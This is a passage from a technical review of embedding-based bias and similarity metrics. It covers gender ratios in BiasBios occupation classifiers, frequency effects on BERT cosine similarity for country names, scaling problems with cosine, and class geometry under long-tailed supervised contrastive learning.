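GAH(l,m) = P(ŷ = m | y = l, female) − P(ŷ = m | y = l, male)

Here y is the true occupation and ŷ the predicted one. If l and m are the same, the formula gives the difference in accuracy between women and men.

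The classifier's errors on surgeons are consistent with the distances. It identified female and male surgeons correctly about equally often, but when it was wrong, it tended to label the women as dentists and the men as physicians. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this difference. Female attorneys had the lowest of the highlighted ratios, 0.94 to paralegals, but Maity and colleagues found no corresponding gender difference in the errors on attorneys.

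The classifier did confuse those two occupations in the other direction, labelling 66% of female paralegals and 61% of male paralegals as attorneys. It correctly labelled only 14% of the women and 11% of the men, the lowest accuracies of any occupation. The gender allocation harm from paralegal to attorney is only 0.05, because the classifier made this error at similar rates for both genders. The gender ratio is also poorly suited to detecting this failure, because for paralegals it measures the position of the men, who are the minority, although most of the people affected are women.

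Maity and colleagues hypothesize that this mismatch arises because a classifier may ignore features that count toward the distance, as the first encoder in the example above illustrates. A classifier could separate surgeons from dentists using the second coordinate and ignore the third, so it would make no more errors for women than for men, even though the ratio is 0.95. With the second encoder, a classifier could not tell female surgeons from female dentists by their means.

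They did not test the hypothesis, but a test would be simple. With 28 occupations, a linear classifier can use at most 28 of the hundreds of independent directions in a BERT embedding. One could project the embeddings onto those directions and recompute the ratio. If the value for attorneys and paralegals rose above 1 while the value for surgeons and dentists stayed below it, the hypothesis would explain both results.

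The errors on paralegals' biographies may come more from the classifier than from the encoder. Attorneys account for 8.3% of the training data and paralegals for 0.4%, so if a biography fits both occupations equally well, "attorney" is about 20 times as likely to be correct. A classifier trained to minimise its average error will learn to favour "attorney" even from good embeddings.

Maity and colleagues weighted the training examples in three ways. The first gave every biography the same weight. The second gave women and men equal total weight within each occupation but kept each occupation's share of the overall weight unchanged. Each male paralegal then counts for nearly six times as much as each female one, but paralegals as a whole still account for 0.4% of the overall weight. The third also gave every occupation the same total weight, which raises the paralegals' share to 3.6%.

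Balancing the genders removed the gender gap in accuracy for nurses and reduced it for DJs and models, though it remained large for both. Balancing the occupations as well had little further effect on gender gaps, but it mostly fixed another common error, labelling interior designers as architects, and reduced the errors for paralegals. Interior designers must therefore still have been largely separable from architects in the embeddings, and most of their errors came from the classifier's bias towards the larger class. The paralegals' remaining errors could come from the encoder or from having only about 1,000 training examples, a number that weighting cannot increase.

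The gap for surgeons also depends on the classifier. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained one on lists of the words in each biography, without balancing the genders, and it recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it correctly identified. Across occupations, the gender gap in accuracy had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of women. Error rates can therefore show a clear link to underrepresentation in this dataset, but the gender ratio has not yet done so.

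### Do embedding metrics predict bias in applications?

Language researchers have studied this question longer than they have studied collapse. They call a bias metric intrinsic if it uses only a model's internal representations, and extrinsic if it measures how well an application works for different groups. The gender ratio is intrinsic and gender allocation harm is extrinsic.

The best-known intrinsic metric is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For example, it can take the average cosine similarity of male words to career words, minus their average similarity to family words, and compare this difference with the same difference for female words. Like the gender ratio, it compares average cosines within one model and has no outside baseline.

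Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts bias in applications. They made English and Spanish word embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the training text or by adjusting the finished embeddings. They then used each version in systems for detecting hate speech or, in English only, for working out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of models, WEAT and the systems' performance gaps had no relationship that held in all conditions. For pronouns, the two had a moderate positive correlation with one type of embedding and none with the other. For hate speech, some correlations were negative.

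Part of the problem was a mismatch between the metrics. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests, so that both metrics measured the same bias. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed low or absent for hate speech. When WEAT was zero, the pronoun system still had a performance gap of about 0.1 in F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

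The closest evidence for the gender ratio comes from Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov's *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), which also used BiasBios. They trained a language model to predict occupations from the original biographies and from altered versions of the dataset, such as one with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. They then compared two intrinsic metrics, CEAT, a version of WEAT for embeddings that depend on context, and how easily a probe could extract a person's gender from the embeddings. CEAT explained at most 8% of the variation in any measure of application bias, while the ease of extracting gender explained up to 35%, and up to 57% after they retrained the classifier on the original data.

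This does not prove that distances are worse predictors than probes, because, as Orgad and colleagues point out, they ran the probe on the biographies but computed CEAT on other text. The choice of text can matter a lot. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) ran the same kind of probe on sentences designed to test pronouns, and the share of variation it explained fell from 57% to 2.5%. Maity and colleagues avoided this problem by computing distances and errors on the same type of text. They could correlate the gender ratio with gender allocation harm across all 756 pairs of occupations, which would be more informative than discussing a few pairs.

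The makeup of the test set can also distort application metrics. When Orgad and Belinkov tested a classifier on the original biographies, the gender gap in precision correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in an occupation. On a test set with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, the correlation was −0.89. Precision depends on how many people of each gender are in the test set, so a distance metric judged against the precision gap could appear to succeed or fail because of the test data. Gender allocation harm is less affected because it compares rates among women and men who share a true occupation.

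Research on newer language models has not settled the question. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, with weak correlations in some studies and stronger ones in others, especially for prompting and summarising. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the disagreement to studies using different metrics for the two kinds of bias. Using one metric for both, it found that Llama 3 8B's gender bias about each occupation leaned the same way before and after prompting. However, that metric uses the probabilities of the model's answers, not distances between embeddings. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves out embedding metrics, citing a survey that found them less reliable because bias in embeddings does not always appear in generated text.

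The most recent test, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), measures what a model associates with a person separately from how it treats that person. It gave eight current language models Chilean surnames that were common, rare or linked to the elite. When asked to guess each person's background, seven models gave elite names a significantly higher probability of high status than they gave common names. The models then scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid. For five models, the effect of an elite name on the score was within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 percentage points, but elite names had almost no effect on its decisions.

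Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20, with a p-value of 0.63. Because there was hardly any effect on decisions, this is weak evidence about how well associations predict harm where harm occurs. It does show that a strong association is not enough to produce biased decisions. Abdullah X measured associations through the models' answers, which are more directly related to decisions than distances between embeddings are.

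### Whether closeness is itself a harm

A weak correlation with errors would not matter if the closeness were itself harmful. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that all their tests were classification tasks, which capture harms of allocation better than harms of representation. Someone who believes it is wrong to lump female attorneys together with paralegals, whether or not a decision follows, can therefore accept all of the results above and still hold that belief. On this view, judging the gender ratio by how well it predicts classification errors confuses the two kinds of harm that Crawford distinguished.

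Orgad and Belinkov are more sceptical. They argue that it is clear who is harmed and how if a classifier passes over qualified women, whereas the consequences are unclear if female names are merely closer to family words. They accept that intrinsic metrics can measure representational harm, but only in some cases. Orgad and colleagues go further, calling such a bias only theoretically harmful without evidence from a concrete task.

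*Measuring What Matters* uses four terms from safety engineering. An attribute is an observable property of a system, a criterion is the threshold for its safe range, a hazard is a condition outside that range that could lead to harm, and a harm is an adverse experience in someone's life. In these terms, the gender ratio is an attribute, 1 is the criterion, and a value of 0.94 is at most a hazard. Maity and colleagues call the metric a harm, but they describe values below 1 as "a warning sign of gender stereotyping", which is closer to a hazard. However, the criterion comes from the arithmetic of the ratio, and nobody has shown that people are worse off at 0.94 than at 1.06.

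Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, argue that researchers should define a concept precisely before choosing a metric for it. To define unfair outcomes, they ask what benefit or harm people receive, which differences between people are relevant, in that they may justify unequal treatment, and which are irrelevant. An outcome is fair if people who are alike in the relevant respects have the same prospects, regardless of the irrelevant ones. They designed this definition for generative AI, but it also fits gender allocation harm, where the benefit is a correct label, occupation is the relevant difference and gender the irrelevant one. The gender ratio involves the same two differences but measures distances rather than a benefit people receive.

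A defender of the ratio could reasonably object that this definition covers unfair outcomes but leaves out disrespectful representations. But the ratio would still have to measure what makes a representation disrespectful. If the wrong is treating female surgeons as dentists, the ratio is a poor measure, because it can take the same value with no collapse and with a complete one. It is a better measure if the wrong is giving gender more weight than occupation, because a value below 1 roughly indicates such weighting, apart from differences in spread. Whether that weighting wrongs anyone is a moral question. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a classifier could use gender information when predicting an occupation without being less accurate for one gender.

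Bias in embeddings also matters in practice, even when it causes no errors at present. When Orgad and colleagues trained on equal numbers of women and men, the correlation between an occupation's accuracy gap and its share of women fell from 0.76 to 0.32. When they then froze the encoder and retrained only the classifier on the original data, the correlation rose to 0.70. The embeddings still contained a bias that was not visible in the first classifier's results. Developers often reuse an encoder for new tasks, so testing it in one application cannot show that it is safe for others.

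In some applications, embedding distance directly determines the outcome. For example, a recruiter might pick the biography of a female attorney and ask for the most similar candidates. A search engine that ranks people by cosine distance uses every direction of the embedding, so the explanation that a classifier ignores some directions does not apply. With a ratio of 0.94, female paralegals would, on average, be closer to her than male attorneys. Female attorneys would lose out if searches that started from male attorneys also ranked them lower than equally qualified men. The gender ratio does not measure this directly, but a researcher could count how often it happens using the embeddings that Maity and colleagues already have.

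## Country names in language models, and how word frequency distorts cosine

The gender ratio for biographies does not involve class sizes, so it cannot show whether rarity moves embeddings. Country names allow a more direct test, because one can treat each name as a class and count how often it appears in the training text. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, did this for BERT, the language model that Maity and colleagues later trained on biographies, and found that the embeddings of rarely mentioned countries are slightly more alike. BERT dates from 2018 and its error rates are outdated, but the study's measurement problem is still relevant. Cosine similarity in BERT depends on how frequent a word is, even among words that people judge equally similar.

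### Distances between country names

BERT splits text into tokens. A word in its fixed vocabulary is a single token, and any other word is broken into several. Of the 193 United Nations members, 134 have single-token names, while others, such as Grenada and Eswatini, have names that are split. When Zhou and colleagues represented each split name by the average of its tokens, split names were more similar to one another than whole names were (0.668 against 0.628). The result reversed when they used only the first token, with split names less similar to one another than whole names (0.589 against 0.625).

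Their main comparison uses only the 134 whole names. They estimated each name's frequency from a 2020 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of books, and took its embedding from BERT's last four layers. The average cosine similarity was 0.610 among the least frequent tenth of names and 0.582 among the most frequent tenth. France had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59.

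Frequency explained 8% of the variation in how similar a country was to all the others, and 9% when every name appeared in the same 20 sentences. The effect is small. According to the regression, the average cosine distance from other countries is about 0.380 for a name with 300,000 mentions and about 0.366, or 4% less, for a name with 30,000.

Using identical sentences removes differences between the test contexts, but not differences in what BERT learned about the countries. Many rarely mentioned countries are small island states, which may really have more in common than France and China do. A balanced model would need training text that mentions every country equally often. The study also doesn't measure collapse onto a similar class. Similarity among rare names is closer to a measure of minority collapse, and similarity to all countries averages over similar and dissimilar ones. A direct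 test would need to measure whether Barbados, for example, moves toward Jamaica in particular.

### Predicting the missing country

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise countries. They took 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of the 134 names, hid the name, and had the model fill the gap. They repeated the test with Multilingual BERT, which was also trained on Wikipedia articles in 104 other languages, and RoBERTa, which was trained on far more text. The table shows how often each model was right.

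| Countries by GDP | BERT | Multilingual BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 26% | 15% | 14% |
| Second quarter | 26% | 18% | 22% |
| Third quarter | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| Highest quarter | 42% | 29% | 39% |

The paper's text gives 26% for low-frequency countries and 42% for high-frequency countries, but its table groups countries by GDP. The gap was 16 percentage points for BERT and 25 for RoBERTa, so more training text did not close it.

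These errors don't show that close embeddings cause wrong predictions, because the study never compares a country's distinctness with its accuracy. A model can also favour common names because they are usually the right answer in ordinary text. Each country was the correct answer equally often in this test, so any ten should have received about 7.5% of the guesses. The ten that BERT predicted most received 25%, and the ten it predicted least received 2%.

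To try to fix the problem, Zhou and colleagues trained BERT further on 1,000 sentences for each of 20 randomly chosen countries. Accuracy on those countries rose from 32% to 45%, while accuracy on the rest fell from 32% to 29%. But the 20 countries' share of all guesses rose from 18% to 44%, although they were the right answer only 15% of the time. Much of the gain may therefore have come from BERT guessing those names more often. Measuring the cosine distances again after this training would have shown whether the names had also become more distinct.

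### Which countries are rare

The number of times a country's name appears in BERT's training data had a correlation of 0.82 with the country's GDP. The "richer" countries in the paper's title are those with large economies, which don't necessarily have high incomes per person. India appears about 505,000 times in the training data, while Qatar, which is far richer per person, appears about 23,000 times.

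The pattern also holds in more recent image datasets. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) counted how often each country appeared in the captions of two large collections. The counts had correlations of 0.84 and 0.81 with GDP, but only 0.27 with GDP per person.

Income per person does correlate with accuracy in some tests of newer language models. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found smaller prediction errors for countries with higher GDP per person, which explained 11% to 27% of the variation, depending on the model. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports a similar relationship for most model families when they simulate the values of national populations. Both studies tested the models' outputs, so they don't establish that the embeddings of poorer countries lie closer together.

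### Cosine and human judgements

The same three researchers and Dallas Card also examined cosine itself. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh et al., 2022), they compared BERT's cosine similarities with people's judgements of meaning.

Their first dataset contains about 5,400 pairs of sentences that use the same word, with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. Among pairs with the same meaning, each doubling of the word's frequency lowered the cosine by 0.011, or by 0.010 after they accounted for the word's number of senses, its part of speech and whether its form changed. The cosine threshold that best matched the labels was 0.8. In the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, experts labeled 54% as having the same meaning, but only 25% passed the threshold.

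The second dataset has similarity ratings from 1 to 10, including ratings for pairs of different words. For pairs with the same rating, doubling the frequency of both words lowered the cosine by about 0.008. Doubling the frequency of just one word should therefore lower it by about 0.004.

This is almost exactly the size of the effect in the regression for country names, where doubling a country's frequency lowered its average similarity to the others by 0.0042. Both studies used the same version of BERT, the same layers and the same method of estimating frequency. The general effect of frequency on cosine is therefore large enough to explain the whole relationship between rarity and similarity among countries. It may not be the real explanation, because nobody collected ratings of how similar the countries are, but the distances alone are not good evidence that BERT lost information about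 rare countries.

### A geometric explanation

BERT gives a word a different embedding in each sentence, so each word has many embeddings. Zhou and colleagues took ten sentences for each of 39,621 words and found the smallest ball containing each word's embeddings. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Frequent words tend to have more senses, but frequency still helped predict the radius after they accounted for the number of senses.

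They explain in two dimensions how a larger ball could lower the cosine. Suppose the centre of the ball is 10 units from the origin and its radius is 4. Seen from the origin, the ball spans an angle of about 47 degrees. Let the embedding of a second word point along one edge of the ball. A cosine of at least 0.8 requires an angle of at most 37 degrees, so 78% of the span meets this threshold. If the radius grows to 6 and the second embedding still points along the edge, the span grows to 74 degrees and only half of it meets the threshold, so more uses of the frequent word fall below it.

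Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this argument does not explain why frequent words are less similar to themselves across sentences. Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, add that the argument does not extend to the hundreds of dimensions in real embeddings. They suggest instead that frequent words have longer average vectors, and that dividing by these lengths makes the cosine smaller. But lengthening a vector multiplies its dot product with any other vector by the same factor, so length alone cannot change a cosine. Their correction, which reduces each length according to the word's frequency, cut the frequency effect by 52% for pairs with the same meaning and 57% for pairs with different meanings. They fitted the correction to human labels, so it can work even if their explanation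 is wrong.

The effect of spread on average cosine distance, described in the CIFAR-10 section, suggests an explanation that works in any number of dimensions. If a frequent word's embeddings point in more varied directions, their average is a shorter vector once each embedding is scaled to length one. This lowers the word's average cosine with itself. It also lowers its average cosine with other words, even if the angles between the average vectors stay the same, as long as those angles are below 90 degrees.

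The gap between 0.610 and 0.582 for country names would arise if the average vectors of rare names were only 2.4% longer, which would make two uses of a rare name about 5% more similar. According to the regression on word pairs with the same meaning, a tenfold difference in frequency is enough to produce that increase in similarity if the cosine starts near 0.8, and India appears 37 times as often as Barbados.

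### Rarity without a change in meaning

*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence, because its experiment deliberately made a word rarer. It studied static embeddings, an older kind that gives each word a single vector wherever it appears. The researchers trained three standard types on Wikipedia, first on the original text and then on versions from which they had randomly deleted sentences containing "he". This cut the occurrences of "he" from about 12 million to as few as 10,000, while "she" stayed above 3 million.

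Randomly deleting occurrences of "he" leaves its typical contexts unchanged, so its meaning should stay the same. But other words' cosine similarities to "he" and "she" changed so much that some gender associations reversed. In GloVe embeddings, "war" and "battle" became more strongly associated with female than "hostess" once "he" was rare enough.

Valentini and colleagues also shuffled all the words in Wikipedia at random and trained embeddings on the result. Every word kept its frequency but lost its meaningful contexts, so no pair of words should have been more similar than any other. The similarities still depended heavily on frequency, and frequent words were the most similar to each other, the opposite of the pattern in BERT. We therefore can't apply the same correction to every encoder or assume that rarity always moves distances in the same direction.

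Word frequency also affects embeddings in newer language models. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) tracked token embeddings during the training of Pythia, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT, and found that the embeddings of rare tokens varied more from one checkpoint to the next. Variation between checkpoints differs from variation across sentences, so this result does not establish whether cosine understates the similarity of frequent words in these models.

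Even if no meaning is lost, such shifts matter in search systems that rank results by cosine. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested eight neural retrievers by giving each a query about a related topic and checking whether the right entity ranked in the top 50 of 800. One retriever, Contriever, succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random ranking. The position of an entity's embedding predicted how often a retriever would find it, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78. An entity could therefore be harder to find if its frequency, or anything else, puts its embedding in a position associated with poor retrieval.

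### Arbitrary scaling

Factors other than meaning and word frequency can also affect a cosine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that some training objectives do not determine the cosines at all. Their example is matrix factorisation, a method for recommending items such as films. It gives every user and every film a vector, and predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors.

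Suppose a user has the vector (3, 1) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predicted scores are 4 and 2, and the cosine between the films is 0. Now double the first coordinate of every film and halve the second, and do the reverse for every user. The user becomes (1.5, 2), and the films become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The scores are still 4 and 2, so the model makes the same recommendations, but the cosine between the films has risen from 0 to 0.88.

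The training penalty determines whether this rescaling is possible. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and film matrices, as in one common objective, every such rescaling gives the same loss. Steck and colleagues show that when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these rescalings makes the cosine between every pair of different items exactly zero. A second objective penalises the two matrices separately and gives unique cosines, but they may still not reflect similarity in meaning. Steck and colleagues prove their results only for linear models, but they expect similar problems in deep networks.

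*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective is at fault. If training itself scales the vectors to length one, a rescaling that changes their lengths is not allowed. Scaling them afterwards does not help, because the arbitrary choice has already affected their directions. The proof overlooks some special cases. For the two films above, scaled to length one, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at one and raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5. But with many varied items, almost no rescaling preserves every length, so the reply holds in practice.

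Bouhsine lists SimCLR, the method behind the CIFAR-10 results, as safe because its loss uses normalised vectors. That protects the vectors that enter the loss, but not necessarily the ones that Maity and colleagues measured. If they measured distances before SimCLR's extra network, that network's first layer could undo a rescaling of the encoder's output. Arbitrary scaling is still unlikely to explain their main result, because the RH ratios barely changed over ten training runs, and the scaling would have to shift in the same way each time automobiles were rare. It is also unclear which layer they measured for their BERT embeddings of biographies. The country-name study is less protected, because BERT's original training does not normalise its embeddings.

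### Controls for frequency and scaling

Making a class rare can therefore change its cosine distances without any loss of meaning. A comparison class as frequent as the similar class helps to detect this. Suppose one language model is trained on the full text and another on the same text with most mentions of Barbados removed. The distance from Barbados to Jamaica may be smaller in the second model because Barbados has lost some of its meaning, or only because it is rarer. If the distance to an unrelated country with as many mentions as Jamaica falls equally, frequency is the likelier explanation. Valentini and colleagues recommend similar matching for bias metrics, using groups of words with similar average frequencies.

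An even cleaner test would replace a random 1% of the mentions of France with an invented name before training. The invented name would appear in the same kinds of contexts as France, but about a hundredth as often. Any consistent difference between the two names' distances to other countries would be due to rarity alone, including any information the model fails to learn from fewer examples. A probe trained on equal numbers of examples of each name could then test whether information had been lost.

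The vehicle–animal pairs in CIFAR-10 already serve as matched controls, since all the common classes are the same size. But they have a blind spot. If the averages for vehicles and animals are nearly at right angles, a change in spread barely affects the distance between them. One can correct for spread directly by calculating the angle θ between the class averages:

cos θ = [1 − D(l,m)] / √([1 − D(l,l)] [1 − D(m,m)])

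The distortion in BERT cannot explain why automobiles moved toward trucks, because rare words in BERT are less spread out, while the rare CIFAR-10 classes became more spread out.

A second distance measure can reveal problems with scaling if it can rank pairs differently from the first. For vectors of length one, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so the two always give the same ranking. Euclidean distance between the unnormalized vectors also reflects their lengths. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) found that SimCLR and SimSiam encoders trained on CIFAR-10 give shorter embeddings to images unlike their training data. Rare automobiles might also have shorter embeddings, which cosine would miss. But Euclidean distance also depended on word frequency in Valentini and colleagues' shuffled text, so agreement between the two measures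 does not rule out a frequency effect.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tests 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders. On ten encoders whose embeddings varied fairly evenly in all directions, no alternative was meaningfully better than cosine at matching human labels. On the other nine, where a few directions held much of the variance, the best alternatives raised the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 on average. One of them compares the rank order of the coordinates, so a single huge coordinate cannot dominate the result. In GPT-2, an extreme case, one coordinate held 41% of the variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. Parupudi recommends checking the largest coordinate's share of the variance before relying on cosine, and treats a share above 1% as a warning.

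Texts should also be of similar length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and measured how similar they were. As length increased from 10 to 150 words, average similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with the BGE encoder but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet. If paralegals write shorter biographies than attorneys, the difference in length could affect the measured distance between the two groups with some encoders.

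Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, trained a classifier to identify words from their BERT embeddings, and used the probability that it mistakes one word for another as their similarity. This measure's correlations with three sets of human ratings were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.44, compared with 0.59, 0.54 and 0.39 for cosine. It can also differ by direction, so automobiles could be more similar to trucks than trucks are to automobiles. However, using it to predict misclassification would be circular, because it already measures a classifier's confusion.

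## Supervised contrastive learning on imbalanced images

Most comparisons so far involved chosen pairs of classes, such as automobiles and trucks. A dataset with 1,000 classes has about half a million pairs, and nobody knows in advance which ones will merge. Li, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Supervised Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Recognition*, therefore measured how far each class lies from the classes nearest to it. They used long-tailed image sets, in which a few classes have many images and most have few. They trained their encoders with supervised contrastive learning, where images with the same label form positive pairs.

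### Distance to the nearest classes

Li and colleagues scale every embedding to length one. The centre cᵢ of class i is the average of its embeddings, also scaled to length one. With C classes, and Fᵢ as the set of embeddings in class i, they define three averages:

A = (1/C) Σᵢ (1/|Fᵢ|²) Σ ‖v − v′‖, over all v and v′ in Fᵢ

U = (1/(C(C − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖, over all j other than i

U_k = (1/(Ck)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖, over the k classes j nearest to i

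The within-class alignment A is the average distance between two images of the same class, so a low value means tight classes. The between-class uniformity U is the average distance between the centres of two classes. The neighbourhood uniformity U_k is the same average, but includes only each class's k nearest classes. All three use straight-line distances, which run from 0 to 2 for vectors of length one. The centres also have length one, so U and U_k depend only on the angles between them and avoid the effect that spread has on the average cosine distance D.

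The first two averages, A and U, can stay the same even when two classes are very close together. Suppose one encoder places the centres of automobiles, trucks and horses 1.33 apart from one another, while a second places automobiles and trucks 0.1 apart and horses 1.95 from both. U is 1.33 for both encoders, and A is also the same if two images of the same class are 0.3 apart on average in each. However, U₁ falls from 1.33 for the first encoder to 0.72 for the second.

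Even U₁ understates the collapse, because it includes the horses, whose nearest class is 1.95 away. The separate values for automobiles and trucks are both 0.1. A larger k makes the collapse even harder to detect. For example, a class that sits exactly on one neighbour and 0.97 from nine others has an average distance of 0.87 to its ten nearest classes, the same as a class that is 0.87 from all ten.

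### KCL and TSC

Li and colleagues used these measures to compare two training methods. In ordinary supervised contrastive learning, images from common classes have more positives in a batch than images from rare classes. K-positive contrastive learning (KCL) draws the same number of positives for every image (six in these experiments) and adds an altered copy of the image itself.

Li and colleagues propose targeted supervised contrastive learning (TSC), which computes one target point per class before training and spreads the targets as far apart as possible. After each training step, it matches classes to targets to minimise the distance between the class centres and their targets. An extra loss term then pulls each image toward its class's target.

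The table shows results on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Common classes have more than 100 training images, medium ones 20 to 100, and rare ones fewer than 20. Each accuracy comes from a linear classifier trained on the finished encoder, with classes sampled equally. In every cell, the first value is for KCL and the second for TSC.

| Classes | Within-class alignment, A | Between-class uniformity, U | Neighbourhood uniformity, U₁₀ | Accuracy |
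|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.71 / 0.71 | 1.33 / 1.38 | 0.94 / 1.02 | 62.4% / 63.5% |
| Medium | 0.69 / 0.70 | 1.32 / 1.38 | 0.89 / 1.02 | 49.0% / 49.7% |
| Rare | 0.72 / 0.74 | 1.30 / 1.37 | 0.87 / 1.05 | 29.5% / 30.4% |
| All | 0.70 / 0.71 | 1.32 / 1.38 | 0.91 / 1.02 | 51.5% / 52.4% |

Under KCL, rare classes are only 2% closer than common ones to other classes in general, but 7% closer to their ten nearest classes. Neighbourhood uniformity therefore picks up a difference that the overall average nearly misses. TSC removes the difference and raises the overall value by 0.11. (The paper's text gives the increase as 0.17, which does not match its table.)

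The accuracies give less support to the idea that close neighbours explain the errors on rare classes. TSC moved rare classes 21% farther from their nearest neighbours, but accuracy on rare classes rose by only 0.9 points, slightly less than on common classes. The gap in accuracy between common and rare classes was 32.9 points under KCL and 33.1 under TSC. Rare classes may contain harder images, but that would not explain why moving them away from their neighbours helped so little.

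Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that it matters which classes are neighbours. They assigned the targets at random and kept the assignment fixed, so a class could end up next to unrelated ones. The targets were just as well spaced, but accuracy fell to 50.8%, below KCL's.

They also counted the steps between each class and its ten nearest classes in embedding space, using WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. A cougar and an ice bear, for example, are six steps apart. If rare classes had collapsed mainly onto similar ones, they should be fewer steps from their neighbours than common classes are. Under KCL, the average was 7.42 steps for rare classes and 7.35 for common ones. These averages give no sign of such a collapse, although it could still have happened in a few classes.

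Both methods have since been superseded. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Subclass-balancing Contrastive Learning for Long-tailed Recognition*, divided each common class into clusters about as large as a rare class and reached 53.4% accuracy on ImageNet-LT, or 59.5% when combined with another method. They also trained a new classifier on TSC's embeddings, limiting the size of its weights. Its accuracy on rare classes was 41.6%, compared with the 30.4% that Li and colleagues reported for TSC, and accuracy on common classes hardly changed. The better classifier thus gained about 11 points on rare classes, many times what TSC had gained by spacing those classes out. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 experiments, where the classifier's lack of labelled automobiles caused most of the confusion with trucks.

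Hou and colleagues also compared the distance from an image to its own class with its distance to all other classes. On a 100-class CIFAR dataset, the distance to other classes was larger, and it was about the same for common, medium and rare classes. They take this stability as a sign that the classes are evenly spread. But like U, a distance averaged over 99 other classes would barely change if a rare class merged with one of them. Their method's accuracy on this dataset was 64.4% for common classes and 22.2% for rare ones.

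### Which classes merge

Li and colleagues attribute poor spacing to the small size of the rare classes, which means that few pairs in the loss consist of two rare images. To illustrate, they trained two-dimensional embeddings of planes, cats and dogs. The three class centres were evenly spaced when the classes were the same size, but the two rare classes began to merge when the ratio was 100 to 1 to 1.

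Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data*, formalize this explanation. They prove that under imbalance, neither the ordinary supervised loss nor a "balanced" version called BCL reaches its minimum at equal angles. BCL gives every class equal weight among the images that a given image is pushed away from, but it still sums the loss over all images, so common classes dominate the total.

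Their formula for BCL implies that, at equal angles, the push between two classes is proportional to the sum of their sizes. For classes of 100, 1 and 1, the push between the common class and a rare one is therefore 50.5 times as strong as the push between the two rare ones. Jeong and colleagues remove this imbalance by averaging the loss within each class and then across classes. They prove that equal angles minimise the resulting loss.

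An unequal push does not necessarily produce a complete merger. When Jeong and colleagues' class-level formula is minimised for one common class and two equally rare ones, the rare classes coincide once the common class is about 17 times as large as each of them. This calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, which is closer to common practice, the required ratio is about a billion. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* proves that such a threshold exists for a broad family of contrastive losses when there is one common class and the rest are equally rare. The minimum of the loss is therefore unlikely to explain complete mergers in encoders trained at low temperatures.

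The mergers could instead be explained by similarity between the classes. If planes were the common class in Li and colleagues' illustration, the two rare classes were cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart even without imbalance. In a second illustration, they trained two-dimensional embeddings of all ten CIFAR-10 classes with an imbalance ratio of 100. Under KCL, cats merged with dogs, and horses, deer and frogs merged with one another. In the usual version of this dataset, ships and trucks are the rarest classes, with 83 and 50 images, so class size alone would have favoured a merger between those two. However, ten classes are crowded in two dimensions, and the same mergers might not occur in an ordinary encoder.

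Jeong and colleagues' own illustration better isolates the effect of class size, because they chose three ImageNet classes at random. Both losses produced equal angles when the classes were the same size, but neither did when the sizes had a ratio of 1,000 to 10 to 1. Similarity is unlikely to have caused this change, since the classes were the same in both cases. Class size can therefore distort the angles by itself, while similarity seems to influence which classes merge.

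### Two classes and a rare minority

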